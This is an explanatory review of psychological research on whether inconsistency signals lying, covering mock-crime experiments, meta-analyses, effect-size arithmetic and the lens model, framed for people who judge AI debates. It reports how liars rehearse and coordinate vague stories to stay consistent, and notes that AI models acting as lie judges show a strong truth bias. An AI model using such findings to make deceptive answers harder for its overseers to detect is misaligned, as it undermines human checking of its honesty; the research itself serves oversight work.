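# Inconsistency as a sign of lying: what research on investigative interviewing found, and what it means for judges of AI debates

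## How lie detection is studied and what counts as an inconsistency

Many people believe that liars cannot keep their story straight. Psychologists call this the consistency heuristic, which treats a consistent account as true and an inconsistent one as a lie. Lawyers appeal to it when they confront a witness with an earlier statement, and detectives use it in interviews. *Strong, but Wrong* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 104 students and 95 police officers in the Netherlands, and 74% of the students and 52% of the officers answered that liars contradict themselves more than truth-tellers do. *Police Officers’ Perceptions of Statement Inconsistency* (Deeb, Vrij and colleagues) asked 71 officers in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom which verbal cues they use to detect lies, and 46% named inconsistency without prompting.

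Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested the belief that inconsistency is a sign of lying by interviewing people they know are lying or telling the truth. Their results matter for judging AI systems by questioning them, because a judge needs to know which inconsistencies indicate a false answer and which are just as common in honest ones.

### The standard experiment

The first difficulty in studying lies is knowing which statements are lies, and in real cases this is often unknown. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, give the example of Scientific Content Analysis, a checklist that police and secret services in many countries use to judge statements. Its supporters cite a study of real criminal suspects in which it reached about 85% accuracy, but nobody knew whether most of those suspects had lied. Laboratory tests in which the researchers knew who was lying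 have found no evidence that the checklist works.

Researchers therefore arrange the lies themselves. They randomly assign volunteers to lie or tell the truth, so the two groups should be alike on average in memory, nervousness and fluency. A reliable difference between their accounts can then be attributed to the lying. In the common mock-crime version, the liars commit a staged offence, usually a small theft, while the truth tellers do something harmless. An interviewer then questions both groups as suspects, and all of them try to appear innocent. In some studies, coders score the interviews for cues, which are observable features of an account that might separate liars from truth tellers. In others, observers read or watch the interviews and decide who lied, and some studies use both methods.

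*Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment of this type by Masip's group. Twenty-four participants committed a mock crime, and 24 others carried out four innocent tasks with an experimenter. All 48 then had to persuade an interviewer that they had spent the time on the innocent tasks. The guilty participants could prepare by asking the experimenter about those tasks. The interviewer held a stopwatch and pressed for quick answers to 16 short questions, some about the core of the story ("What was the first task?") and some about minor details, such as the number of chairs in the office. A week later, without warning, the participants went through the same interview again.

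The researchers compared each suspect's two answers to each question and counted an inconsistency wherever the meaning differed. Under this rule, a suspect who answers "I don't remember" both times is consistent, even though guilty suspects in this experiment gave such evasive answers more often than innocent ones. Other researchers count conflicting details in free accounts, or have coders rate a whole statement on a scale from inconsistent to consistent, so "consistency" does not mean quite the same thing in every study.

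The design also has drawbacks. Participants lie because an experimenter told them to, about an offence that did not matter, and they have little to lose if the interviewer disbelieves them. A real suspect may prepare for much longer and care far more about being believed. But in the laboratory researchers know for certain who lied, and they need to know this to measure how good a cue is.

### Whether a cue exists and whether anyone can use it

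An experiment like this can show whether the cue differs between liars and truth tellers, and whether observers judge better when the cue is available to them. Discussions of lie detection often confuse these two questions. The coders' scores answer the first, but only the observers' verdicts can answer the second. Observers may judge no better even when the cue does distinguish liars from truth tellers.

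In the experiment that Masip and colleagues describe, a statistical model classified each suspect from the consistency scores alone, after the researchers had fitted it to the other 47 suspects. It was right for 33 of the 48 suspects (69%). The interviewers, who gave a verdict immediately after each interview, were right 54% of the time on average. Part of that gap arises because no interviewer conducted both interviews with the same suspect, so none of them could compare the two sets of answers. The sample of 48 suspects is also small. Still, the suspects' answers held information about guilt that the interviewers' verdicts did not reflect.

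*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared two explanations for why observers fail to detect lies. Observers may attend to the wrong cues, or liars may give off so few good cues that attending to the right ones would barely help. Teaching observers better cues could address the first problem, but the second requires interviewers to question people in a way that makes liars and truth tellers behave more differently. Masip and colleagues note that Hartwig and Bond recommended changing the questioning, and most of the interview methods that psychologists have developed since the mid-2000s take this approach.

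### The baseline of 54%

Any method for detecting lies has to be more accurate than people's unaided judgment. The usual estimate of that accuracy comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) covering 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly.

Chance in these studies is 50%, because nearly all of them present equal numbers of lies and truths. People do better than chance by about four statements in a hundred. In the typical study, 41 judges each saw 16 strangers make one statement apiece, most often on video, and the typical statement lasted 52 seconds. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had been trained, had been told what to look for, or knew the speakers beforehand. Their figure therefore describes quick judgments of strangers, and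 accuracy could differ in a long interrogation by someone who knows the case. Average accuracy in individual groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of that variation is sampling noise. Once Bond and DePaulo allowed for it, the studies differed from one another by a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points.

The 54% combines two unequal rates, since judges correctly accepted 61% of the true statements but caught only 47% of the lies. The cause is truth bias, the tendency to believe a statement whether or not it is true. Suspicion does not usefully correct this bias, because in the studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to accept fewer true statements (the correlation was −0.53). The studies differed mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. AI models that serve as lie judges also have a truth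 bias, and *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that it is stronger in the models it covers, including reasoning models, than in people.

Truth bias also makes overall accuracy depend on the proportion of speakers who are lying. If a judge's rates stay at 61% on truths and 47% on lies, the judge will be right about 60% of the time when nine in ten speakers are honest, and about 48% of the time when nine in ten are lying. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines the effects of the even split between truths and lies that almost every experiment uses.

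### Four kinds of inconsistency

Suppose the police suspect a woman of stealing a laptop from her office on a Tuesday evening. She says she had dinner at a restaurant with a friend from seven until nine. Her story can be inconsistent in four ways, and the definitions here follow Deeb and colleagues.

- *Within-statement inconsistency* is a clash between parts of one account given in one interview. The suspect begins by explaining that she and her friend walked to the restaurant, and twenty minutes later she complains about how long it took them to park.
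- *Between-statement inconsistency* is a difference between accounts that the same person gives on separate occasions. In a second interview, a week later, she puts the start of the dinner at eight.
- *Within-group inconsistency* is a difference between the accounts of people who claim to share an experience and whom the police question apart. The suspect remembers paying the bill. Her friend, in another room, remembers paying it himself.
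- *Statement-evidence inconsistency* is a clash between what a person says and independent evidence that the questioner holds. The office door has a log, and it records her key card at 7:40.

The four kinds of inconsistency require different material. A single transcript is enough to find the first, while the second requires another interview with the same person and the third requires an account from someone else. Only the fourth compares the story with evidence other than statements. Even if a suspect tells the dinner story identically five times and a friend's account matches, the door log still contradicts them. Rehearsal cannot remove that contradiction, though it does not necessarily prove her guilt, since a colleague may have borrowed the card.

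When someone tells a story twice, the second version can also differ from the first in several ways. Suppose a suspect says in her first interview that she ate fish, that a waiter dropped a glass and that it was raining when she left. In her second interview, she says she ate steak, doesn't mention the glass, repeats that it was raining, and adds that there was a birthday party at the next table. A changed detail, like the steak, is a *contradiction*. A dropped detail, like the glass, is an *omission*. A newly added detail, like the birthday party, is a *reminiscence*, which some researchers call a commission. The rain is a repetition.

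Of these, only a contradiction is a logical inconsistency. A dropped glass and a birthday party can both be part of the same evening, and honest people often leave out or add such details. CREST's *When does inconsistency matter*, a short guide from a British centre for security research, explains that memories fade between interviews, and that a new interviewer or a differently worded question can bring back a detail that the first one did not. According to CREST, both omitted and added details can be highly accurate, although added ones are sometimes less accurate than omitted ones. Contradictory details have low accuracy, partly because at most one of two conflicting versions can be right. This doesn't establish that the person is lying, since someone can sincerely give both versions and be mistaken in one.

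### Putting a number on a cue

Researchers report how far a cue separates liars from truth tellers as an *effect size*, written d or g. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and g includes a correction for small samples. Suppose coders give every interview an inconsistency score. If liars average 5, truth tellers average 4, and the standard deviation in each group is 2, the effect size is (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5.

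A questioner usually wants to know how far an observation should shift the odds that this particular person is lying. This is the cue's diagnostic value, measured by the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the observation if the person is lying, divided by its probability if the person is telling the truth. If the scores in the example follow normal distributions, about 31% of liars and 16% of truth tellers score above 6, so a score that high has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Multiplying the prior odds of a lie by this ratio gives the updated odds. If a lie and the truth were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a lie rises from 50% to 66%. If only one speaker in ten lies, it rises from 10% to 18%, so the speaker is still probably honest. A score of 6 or less has a ratio of about 0.8 and lowers a 50% probability only to 45%, so a fairly consistent story is weak evidence of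 honesty.

Two formulas convert an effect size into an accuracy that can be compared with Bond and DePaulo's 54%. Both assume that liars' and truth tellers' scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that falls below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

If a person is equally likely to be lying or telling the truth, a judge using only this cue can be right at most Φ(g/2) of the time. The best rule is to put the cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 4.5 in the example, and call everyone above it a liar. Each average is then g/2 standard deviations from the cut-off, so Φ(g/2) of each group falls on the correct side.

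The other formula applies to a judge who faces one liar and one truth teller and must say which is which, which is closer to judging two opposed AI debaters. The best rule is to pick the higher scorer as the liar. The liar's score minus the truth teller's has an average of g and a standard deviation of √2, both in units of the original standard deviation, so the judge is right with probability Φ(g/√2).

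| Effect size g | One person, even odds: Φ(g/2) | Liar and truth teller side by side: Φ(g/√2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 71% |
| 1.4 | 76% | 84% |

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 52 studies, and its estimates run from almost zero for one kind of inconsistency to 1.38 for another, so the range in the table is realistic. A judge who made perfect use of a cue with an effect size of 0.2 would be right 54% of the time, the same as people without help. Bond and DePaulo also express their judges' accuracy as a standardized difference of about 0.40, but that number can't be used in these formulas because it is divided by the spread among judges, and the formulas need the spread among the people they judge.

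The assumption of normal distributions suits a score that varies smoothly from person to person, but not outright contradictions, because most people, lying or not, produce none. Suppose that 10% of liars and 2% of truth tellers contradict themselves in an interview, and that half of the people interviewed are lying. A judge who disbelieves everyone who contradicts themselves and believes everyone else will be right 54% of the time, since most of the liars pass unnoticed. But a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 5, so it raises the probability that a person is lying from 50% to 83%.

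## Do liars contradict themselves more than truth tellers?

The consistency heuristic rests on the idea that liars contradict themselves more than truth tellers because they have to invent a story and keep track of it, whereas truth tellers only have to remember what happened. The Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall argued in *Repeated Interrogations* (1999) that this idea overlooks what liars do to avoid contradicting themselves. According to their *repeat-versus-reconstruct hypothesis*, liars will often be as consistent as truth tellers and may even be more so.

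### Repeating a story and reconstructing an event

Suppose the police suspect an office worker of stealing a laptop, and she says she was at dinner with a friend. If she is lying, she knows the police have reason to doubt her, and she probably believes, like most people, that a changed story looks like a lie. So she settles her story beforehand. When the police question her again a week later, she tries to remember what she told them the first time and repeats it.

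If she is telling the truth, she has less reason to prepare, because innocent people tend to expect that others will see they are honest. In the second interview she thinks back to the dinner and pays little attention to what she said about it before. People reconstruct an event each time they remember it, losing some details and recovering others. Her second account may leave out the waiter who dropped a glass and add the birthday party at the next table, even though she saw both.

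The hypothesis therefore predicts more repetitions from liars, and more omissions and reminiscences from truth tellers. But liars can also forget what they invented, which would make their accounts less consistent. A questioner who compares the accounts sees only the net effect, so liars could appear less consistent than truth tellers, more consistent, or no different.

Psychologists have tested parts of this chain separately. To find out whether liars prepare more, Cahill, Fisher and Rivard (2011) sent some participants to a campus bookshop to carry out a few tasks. Others stayed away but had to convince an interviewer that they had been there. Before the interview, everyone spent five minutes in a waiting room, where they could rate a book of cartoons for humour, rehearse, or do anything else they liked. The liars rated fewer cartoons than the truth tellers, and more of them said they had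 rehearsed.

How well a liar remembers a lie depends partly on the kind of lie. Dianiska and Meissner (2023), in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, explain that people remember a false description fairly well because making one up takes effort. They forget a brief false denial more easily, although repeating the denial helps. A suspect with a full alibi may therefore find it easier to stay consistent than one who simply answered "no" to a series of questions. Liars can also make it easier to stay consistent by saying little. As Hudson, Vrij and colleagues point out in *The devil is in the detail*, a short account leaves the liar fewer details to repeat and gives investigators fewer leads to check.

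### Two people with one alibi

Liars who share an alibi have to match each other's accounts as well as their own earlier ones. Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003), in *Partners in crime*, compared 10 truth-telling pairs with 10 lying pairs. The truthful pairs had lunch together, while the lying pairs had 30 minutes to agree on a false story about doing so. An interviewer then questioned each of the 40 people alone, on two occasions.

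The lying partners agreed with each other more than the truthful partners did. Individual liars and truth tellers were equally consistent from one interview to the next, and truth tellers added more new details. All the interviews together contained only three outright contradictions, too few to analyse.

Twenty pairs is a small sample, and the set-up favoured the liars, who had time to rehearse when the truth tellers did not. The interviewer also asked broad questions about what happened at lunch, which a rehearsed story covers well, and asked much the same questions both times. Other researchers have since asked questions that the liars had not prepared for, and found more contradictions between lying partners than between truthful ones. Still, real suspects who share an alibi often have more than 30 minutes to agree on it, so the advantage Granhag and colleagues gave their liars was realistic.

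In *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016) found only 20 published studies of verbal deception by groups. They attribute the agreement between lying partners to how groups prepare. Lying groups settle on a simple story and keep their answers vague to avoid contradicting each other. Truthful groups prefer to tell everything and assume that their accounts will match. But two honest people can notice and remember different things about the same lunch, and the more each of them tells, the more differences an investigator can find. Vernham and colleagues also describe a terrorist training manual, found by British police in Manchester in 2000, that instructs members to practise answers to the questions they expect and to keep to the cover story even when interrogators show them evidence.

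If lying pairs are consistent because they coordinate, pairs who coordinate badly should be less consistent when they lie than when they tell the truth, and studies of children suggest that they are. In *Remembering the Zoo* (1994), an unpublished experiment with adults, Wagenaar and Dalderop sent six pairs to a zoo and asked six other pairs to invent a visit. Consistent details were about twice as common in the invented accounts. Vredeveldt and Wagenaar ran a similar experiment with children aged 8 to 10 in *Within-Pair Consistency in Child Witnesses* (2013), and found that consistent answers were about twice as common among the truthful pairs. Strömwall and Granhag also found truthful pairs more consistent among 12- and 13-year-olds in *Detecting Deceit in Pairs of Children* (2007). Young children may not realise that their stories need to match, or may be unable to make them match.

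### One person over time

Researchers usually test a single suspect's consistency by having them tell the same story twice. Hudson and colleagues let 160 people choose between two envelopes, one with instructions to steal a USB stick from an empty room and later lie about it, and the other with instructions to watch a short nature documentary and describe this truthfully. Everyone then gave an account twice, with a short break between. Liars and truth tellers made about the same number of omissions and repetitions, but truth tellers added more new details, so the liars' accounts were slightly more consistent overall. Because participants chose their own roles, the two groups may have differed in more than their honesty.

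This matches the result for individuals in the pairs experiment, where repetitions and omissions did not differ significantly either. In both experiments, liars and truth tellers differed only in how much they added. Truth tellers do seem to remember more when they return to the event, as the hypothesis predicted. Hudson and colleagues also predicted that liars would repeat more and omit less than truth tellers, but the results did not support this. Truth tellers may remember an event from an hour earlier well enough to repeat their account as consistently as liars who do so deliberately.

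Even the finding about added details has an exception. In *Repeated Interrogations: Verbal and Non-Verbal Cues to Deception* (2002), Granhag and Strömwall staged a violent incident and interviewed witnesses three times over 11 days. Half told the truth and half lied to protect the perpetrators. The coders found no direct contradictions and no reliable difference in what the two groups repeated or omitted, but the liars added more than the truth tellers. Unlike those in the pairs study, these truth tellers had plenty of time to prepare. That may have made their accounts more fixed, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

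Other researchers have found that liars are less consistent over time. Dianiska and Meissner sent students to search for information in two areas of a university campus. In an interview, the students told the truth about one area and lied about a third, which they had not visited. A week later they described their activities again. Among the 70 students who completed both interviews, the truthful accounts were more consistent and more detailed. In an experiment with 150 people in the thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, liars repeated fewer details across two interviews than truth tellers did, though this could be partly because liars usually say less to begin with. In the mock-crime experiment described by Masip and colleagues, consistency over a week was enough to classify 69% of the suspects correctly.

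These experiments may disagree with the pairs study because, in each of them, at least some of the liars had difficulty repeating a prepared story. Dianiska and Meissner's students had five or six minutes and a sheet of basic facts to build their lie, and then a week to forget it. Masip's suspects did not expect the second interview and had to answer quickly. In the thesis experiment, some participants described two events freely in the first interview and then had to answer specific questions in the second. The repeat-versus-reconstruct hypothesis fits best when the liar has prepared and the questions are predictable, which is probably common in ordinary interviews.

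### Which inconsistencies go with error

The hypothesis assumes that honest accounts change from one telling to the next. Researchers have measured how much these accounts change, and how accurate the changed details are, by interviewing honest witnesses twice about an event that the researchers recorded or staged. Dianiska and Meissner summarise one such experiment, by Gilbert and Fisher (2006). Details that witnesses reported both times were 95% accurate. Details they dropped from the second account were 93% accurate, and details they added to it were 87% accurate. Contradictory details were rare and only 49% accurate.

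At most one of two conflicting answers can be right, so 49% is close to the maximum of 50%. So in nearly every contradiction, the witness answered correctly in one interview and wrongly in the other.

Some other experiments, including one by Brock, Fisher and Cutler (1999), have found lower accuracy for added details. But in Gilbert and Fisher's results, the details that witnesses dropped or added, which an investigator might hold against them, were nearly all true. When Gilbert and Fisher gave witnesses different memory cues in the second interview, the witnesses added more details and dropped fewer, while the number of contradictions stayed about the same. An interviewer could also create omissions or additions by urging a witness to be certain in one interview and to guess in another.

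A simple count of inconsistencies can make an honest suspect look more deceptive than a liar. Suppose an honest suspect gives 40 details in her first interview. In the second she repeats 32 of them, drops 8 and adds 10 new ones. A liar gives 15 details, then repeats 12, drops 2, changes 1 and adds nothing. The honest suspect has 18 inconsistencies and the liar has 3, but only the liar has said two things that cannot both be true. Dividing by the length of the account doesn't solve the problem, because the honest suspect still has the higher rate.

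The example is invented, but the link between saying more and omitting more is real. Dianiska and Meissner interviewed some of their students with a structured method that followed the first account with three probing questions. These students gave more detail than the others at first and left more out a week later, so good interviewing gave a suspicious reader more to call inconsistent. CREST therefore advises interviewers to identify the type of inconsistency before they judge an account by it.

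Even a contradiction is weaker evidence about a witness's other statements than lawyers tend to assume. In the experiments by Fisher and co-workers, the correlation between how often witnesses contradicted themselves and how inaccurate they were overall was generally between 0 and 0.35. At the top of that range, contradictions account for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. In *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (1999), Brewer, Potter and colleagues looked for the reason by dividing witnesses' memories of a bank robbery into five categories: the offender's appearance, the offender's actions, the bystanders' appearance, the bystanders' actions, and objects. Accuracy in one category had no meaningful relationship with accuracy in any other. A witness who describes the robber first as clean-shaven and later as bearded has made an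 error about his face, but may still be right about the gun.

Strong memories of terrible events also change in their minor details. Wagenaar and Groeneweg (1990) compared reports that survivors of a Nazi camp gave in the 1940s with their reports from the 1980s. The survivors described the central events consistently but were sometimes inconsistent about dates and locations.

All these witnesses were trying to be accurate, so their contradictions were honest mistakes. A contradiction could have wider implications when someone is lying, because the whole story may be invented. If the office worker never went to the restaurant, then the fish, the waiter and the birthday party are all false. But a questioner who catches her in a contradiction doesn't yet know whether she invented the evening or misremembered part of it.

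### The four meta-analyses

Individual experiments on inconsistency are small and disagree, so combining them gives a better estimate. The preprint *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 257 effect sizes from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants, and estimates the effect separately for each of the four kinds of inconsistency. The table gives its estimates. A positive g means that liars were less consistent than truth tellers. The percentages come from the conversion formulas and assume a judge who makes perfect use of the cue.

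| Kind of inconsistency | Effect size g | Bayes factor | One case, even odds | Lie and truth side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-statement | 0.22 | 1.9 in favour of a difference | 54% | 56% |
| Between-statement | 0.05 | 9.7 in favour of no difference | 51% | 51% |
| Within-group | 0.39 (not significant) | 1.4 in favour of no difference | 58% | 61% |
| Statement-evidence | 1.38 | Overwhelmingly in favour of a difference | 75% | 84% |

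A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor of 9.7 for between-statement inconsistency means the results are 9.7 times as probable if liars and truth tellers do not differ as they would be if the groups did differ. Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 91% confident that there is no difference. This is evidence that the effect is absent or very small, which is stronger than a failure to find one. Detectives and lawyers who compare a suspect's two statements are relying on the kind of inconsistency with the least support as a sign of lying.

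Results varied around the average, with some experimenters finding liars more consistent over time than truth tellers and others finding them less so. A judge who knew that a particular liar had had no chance to prepare might reasonably give the comparison more weight, but in most cases the judge will not know that.

The within-statement result is statistically significant by the conventional threshold (p = .026), but the Bayes factor of 1.9 is weak evidence of a difference. Someone who initially thought a difference was as likely as not should be only about 66% confident that one exists. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* describes the effect as small and fragile, and attributes it mainly to rare contradictions. Even if the effect is real, it is too small to lift a judge above the 54% accuracy that people manage without help.

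The estimate for within-group inconsistency is larger but much less certain. If the sampling error is approximately normal, the reported p value of .242 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 1.0. Lying groups could therefore be somewhat more consistent than truthful ones, or a great deal less consistent. We would expect such a wide range if the result depends on how well the liars have coordinated and whether they are prepared for the questions. The 58% accuracy in the table is derived from the central estimate and is too uncertain to use as a general figure.

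Only statement-evidence inconsistency shows a large difference between liars and truth tellers, because a liar can't easily fit a story to evidence that the questioner has not yet revealed. A judge who used this cue perfectly would still be wrong in a quarter of cases.

Experiments published before 2014 pointed to much the same conclusion. When interviewers asked ordinary questions, adult liars were usually about as consistent as truth tellers, or more so, both within their own accounts and with their partners. Their accounts matched independent evidence either as well as truth tellers' accounts did or less well. The pooled analysis mainly adds evidence that liars and truth tellers are equally consistent when they repeat their statements. The earlier studies were too small to rule out a modest difference.

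### How much a rare contradiction is worth

A rare contradiction can be strong evidence of a lie even when liars and truth tellers barely differ on average, and some experiments suggest that it is. In *Cognitive Lie Detection* (2009), Walczyk, Mahoney and colleagues used an automated task instead of a human interviewer to ask people about their lives and recent activities. The odds that an answer was consistent with the person's other answers were nearly seven times higher for truth tellers than for liars. If liars are consistent on 80% of their answers, for example, truth tellers are consistent on about 97%, and an inconsistent answer is nearly six times as likely to come from a liar. Rehearsal helped liars only a little in a second experiment, where the odds of consistency were ten times higher for truth tellers than for unrehearsed liars and eight times higher than for rehearsed ones.

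A ratio of six would raise the probability of a lie from 50% to 86%, far more than the pooled average suggests. But Walczyk's participants answered a long series of questions under controlled laboratory conditions, and it is uncertain whether the ratio would be similar in a conversation with a detective. Realistic interviews produce too few contradictions to resolve this uncertainty. The pairs experiment had three, among 20 liars and 20 truth tellers. Even if three different liars had produced them, all three would come from liars by chance about 12% of the time if truth tellers were equally prone to contradict themselves. Hudson and colleagues left contradictions out of their analysis because they occur so rarely in experiments.

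The weight of a contradiction should depend on how easily an honest person could have made the same mistake. If the office worker says in one interview that dinner started at seven and in the next that it started at eight, she may have misremembered. An honest mistake would be much harder to believe if she said in one interview that she was at the restaurant and in the other that she was at home all evening. Most studies count both kinds of contradiction together, and *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* recommends that researchers separate central inconsistencies, like the second, from peripheral ones, like the first. Until they do, the case for giving central contradictions more weight is based on what is known about honest memory, not on a measured difference between liars and truth tellers.

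### Why the published effects may be too large

All these estimates depend on which results researchers publish. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, examined the research on cues to deception and simulated how such a literature develops. He concluded that many published effects may be greatly inflated, because the samples are small, few studies exist for each cue, and positive findings are more likely to be published.

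Suppose that liars and truth tellers truly differ by 0.2 standard deviations on some cue, and that a researcher tests 20 of each. The difference in the sample will be statistically significant only if it is about 0.64 standard deviations or more. If journals accept only significant results, every published estimate in the right direction will be at least three times the true difference. Pooling these studies doesn't remove the error, because the studies that would have balanced them were never published. In *New Findings in Non-Verbal Lie Detection* (2015), Bond, Levine and Hartwig noticed that the longer researchers have studied a cue, the smaller its average effect tends to be, which is consistent with this explanation.

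Inflation would matter most for within-statement inconsistency, where the evidence is already weak and the effect is so small that a modest correction could remove it. The near-zero result for repeated statements is less vulnerable, since a preference for publishing positive findings normally pushes estimates away from zero. That result could still be misleading if some researchers mainly published studies in which liars were less consistent, others mainly published studies in which liars were more consistent, and the two exaggerations cancelled out.

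Evidence against the consistency heuristic can be inflated too. In a comparison of 10 lying pairs with 10 truthful pairs, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. Granhag and colleagues may therefore have overestimated the difference, even if they were right that lying partners agree more than truthful ones.

Even if the true statement-evidence effect were only half the published value, or 0.69, a judge who used this kind of inconsistency perfectly would be right a little over 63% of the time. The uncorrected estimates for every other kind of inconsistency imply lower accuracy.

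## How observers use inconsistency when they judge

Researchers measure consistency by comparing statements detail by detail, and for most kinds of inconsistency they have found little difference between liars and truth tellers. Detectives and jurors rarely compare statements this way, and instead decide whether to believe a story from their overall impression of its consistency. That impression may depend on things that researchers don't count, and it may be wrong even for the kinds of inconsistency that do differ between liars and truth tellers.

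### What observers say they rely on

Deeb and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which up to 87% of police officers agreed that inconsistency indicates lying. The 71 officers in their own survey had more refined views. They associated contradictions and omissions with lying, but repetitions and newly added details with honesty, and they looked for contradictions most. They also preferred to check a story against independent evidence rather than against other statements. The pooled research supports that preference, but not their suspicion of omissions, since the details that honest witnesses drop are usually accurate. Officers with more years of interviewing were less inclined to treat repetition as a sign of honesty (r = −0.31).

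Police officers may not judge statements by the signs they say they use. Strömwall, Granhag and Hartwig, in *Practitioners' beliefs about deception*, describe research by Greuel (1992) on German police officers, focusing on rape cases. Most of the officers named inconsistency and implausibility as signs of a false statement. In real interviews they seldom used either, and relied more on their own stereotyped interpretations of the victim's behavior.

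Experimenters can get closer to actual judgements by asking observers to explain a verdict they have just given. *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) recounts an experiment in which Granhag and Strömwall (2000) showed 125 people videos of three interviews with the same suspect. The most common reason for a verdict was consistency, which 78 people gave. Of these, 38 said the suspect's statements were consistent over time, and 40 said they were inconsistent.

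The viewers agreed that inconsistency suggests lying, but disagreed about whether the same suspect had been consistent. One viewer may have asked whether the main story changed, while another noticed that a detail had disappeared. Some may also have made up their minds first and looked for a reason afterwards. Three interviews nearly always contain some details that change and many that stay the same, so a viewer can justify either verdict by citing consistency or the lack of it.

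### The lens model

Because the reasons observers give are unreliable, researchers also use their verdicts to infer what influences them. One tool for this is the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study perception in general. Observers can't see directly whether someone is lying, so they have to rely on cues, such as how detailed the story is. Researchers calculate two correlations for each cue. The correlation with actual lying shows how well the cue separates liars from truth tellers, and the correlation with observers' verdicts shows how closely the verdicts follow the cue.

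*Why do lie-catchers fail?*, by Hartwig and Bond, applied the model to decades of experiments. Observers tended to call an account a lie if it seemed ambivalent or internally inconsistent (r = 0.49), but this impression correlated only weakly with actual lying (r = 0.19). Each figure comes from just seven groups of speakers, and the category is broader than outright contradiction. But the gap is typical of the 57 cues analyzed, whose average strength of correlation was 0.25 with verdicts and 0.09 with lying.

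Hartwig and Bond then expressed the observers' accuracy as a product of three factors:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (how well the two predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

All four numbers are correlations. The last factor compares two forecasts made from the same cues, one of who is lying and one of whom observers will disbelieve. At 0.93, the forecasts nearly coincide, so observers rely on roughly the right cues in roughly the right proportions. Even if observers weighted the cues perfectly and applied them the same way every time, the last two factors would only rise to 1, and accuracy would reach only 0.36. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, the available cues predicted the right answer much better, with an average correlation of 0.80.

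Hartwig and Bond therefore attributed most of the errors to weak cues and concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong ones. Hudson and colleagues wrongly cite the same analysis as evidence that people often rely on the wrong cues. The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers and had to assume that the two forecasts' errors were unrelated. When they allowed for the relationship usually found in other fields, the match fell to between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still high.

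The gap between 0.49 and 0.19 doesn't by itself show that observers misuse inconsistency. Someone who has to give a verdict and has only one weak cue will be right most often by following it every time, but would be wrong to feel sure of the result.

### Readers and coders compared on the same statements

Hartwig and Bond had to combine experiments that used very different material, whereas Hudson and colleagues applied the lens model to a single set of statements, focusing on consistency. They interviewed people twice, a week apart, about a pleasant and memorable event. Truth tellers described a real event from the past two years, and liars invented one from a prompt such as spending Christmas on a beach. The interviewer asked them to tell everything about it. Hudson and colleagues used transcripts from 16 people, half of them liars, and trained coders counted the details that each person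 repeated, dropped, added or contradicted.

The readers were 285 people recruited through social media. Each read four of the 16 pairs of statements, chosen at random, and decided whether each speaker was lying. They then rated the amount of detail, the overall consistency, and the amount of repetition, omission, reminiscence and contradiction, with definitions provided.

| What readers rated | Agreement with coders (slope) | Correlation with rated overall consistency | Effect on believing the speaker |
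|---|---|---|---|
| Overall consistency | – | – | 2.47 |
| Contradictions | 0.32 | −0.73 | −1.49 |
| Repetitions | 0.21 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| Omissions | 0.25 | −0.46 | −0.60 |
| Detail | 0.51 (first account), 0.54 (second) | – | 0.55 |
| Reminiscences | 0.34 | −0.20 | −0.21 (not significant) |

Readers' belief in a speaker correlated far more strongly with perceived consistency than with perceived detail. Readers mostly used "consistent" to mean that speakers repeated a lot and rarely contradicted themselves. They gave little weight to added details, although these separated liars from truth tellers in several of the repeated-interview experiments.

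The readers' ratings of detail followed the coders' counts fairly well, but Hudson and colleagues found no reliable agreement about repetitions, omissions or contradictions. This finding may overstate the disagreement about contradictions. Hudson and colleagues required a p value below .005 because they ran many tests. The result for contradictions narrowly missed that threshold, but its slope was almost as large as the one for reminiscences, which met it. Still, two people who both call a witness "inconsistent" may mean different things.

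The readers were right 50.88% of the time. They believed about 66% of the true pairs of statements, which implies that they caught only about 36% of the false ones. Accuracy varied much more from one pair to another than from one reader to another.

The statements contained almost no differences for the readers to find, so the experiment doesn't show that relying on consistency misled them. By the coders' counts, liars and truth tellers did not differ significantly in detail or in any of the four components of consistency. The test results imply differences of no more than about 0.4 standard deviations, so a reader who made perfect use of the best of these cues would have been right only about 58% of the time. The experiment shows that people follow their impression of consistency even when it is uninformative, but not how well they would do if liars really were less consistent. Masip and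 colleagues used interviews designed to make liars less consistent, and readers without any instructions were right about 75% of the time, apparently by using evasive answers as well as inconsistencies.

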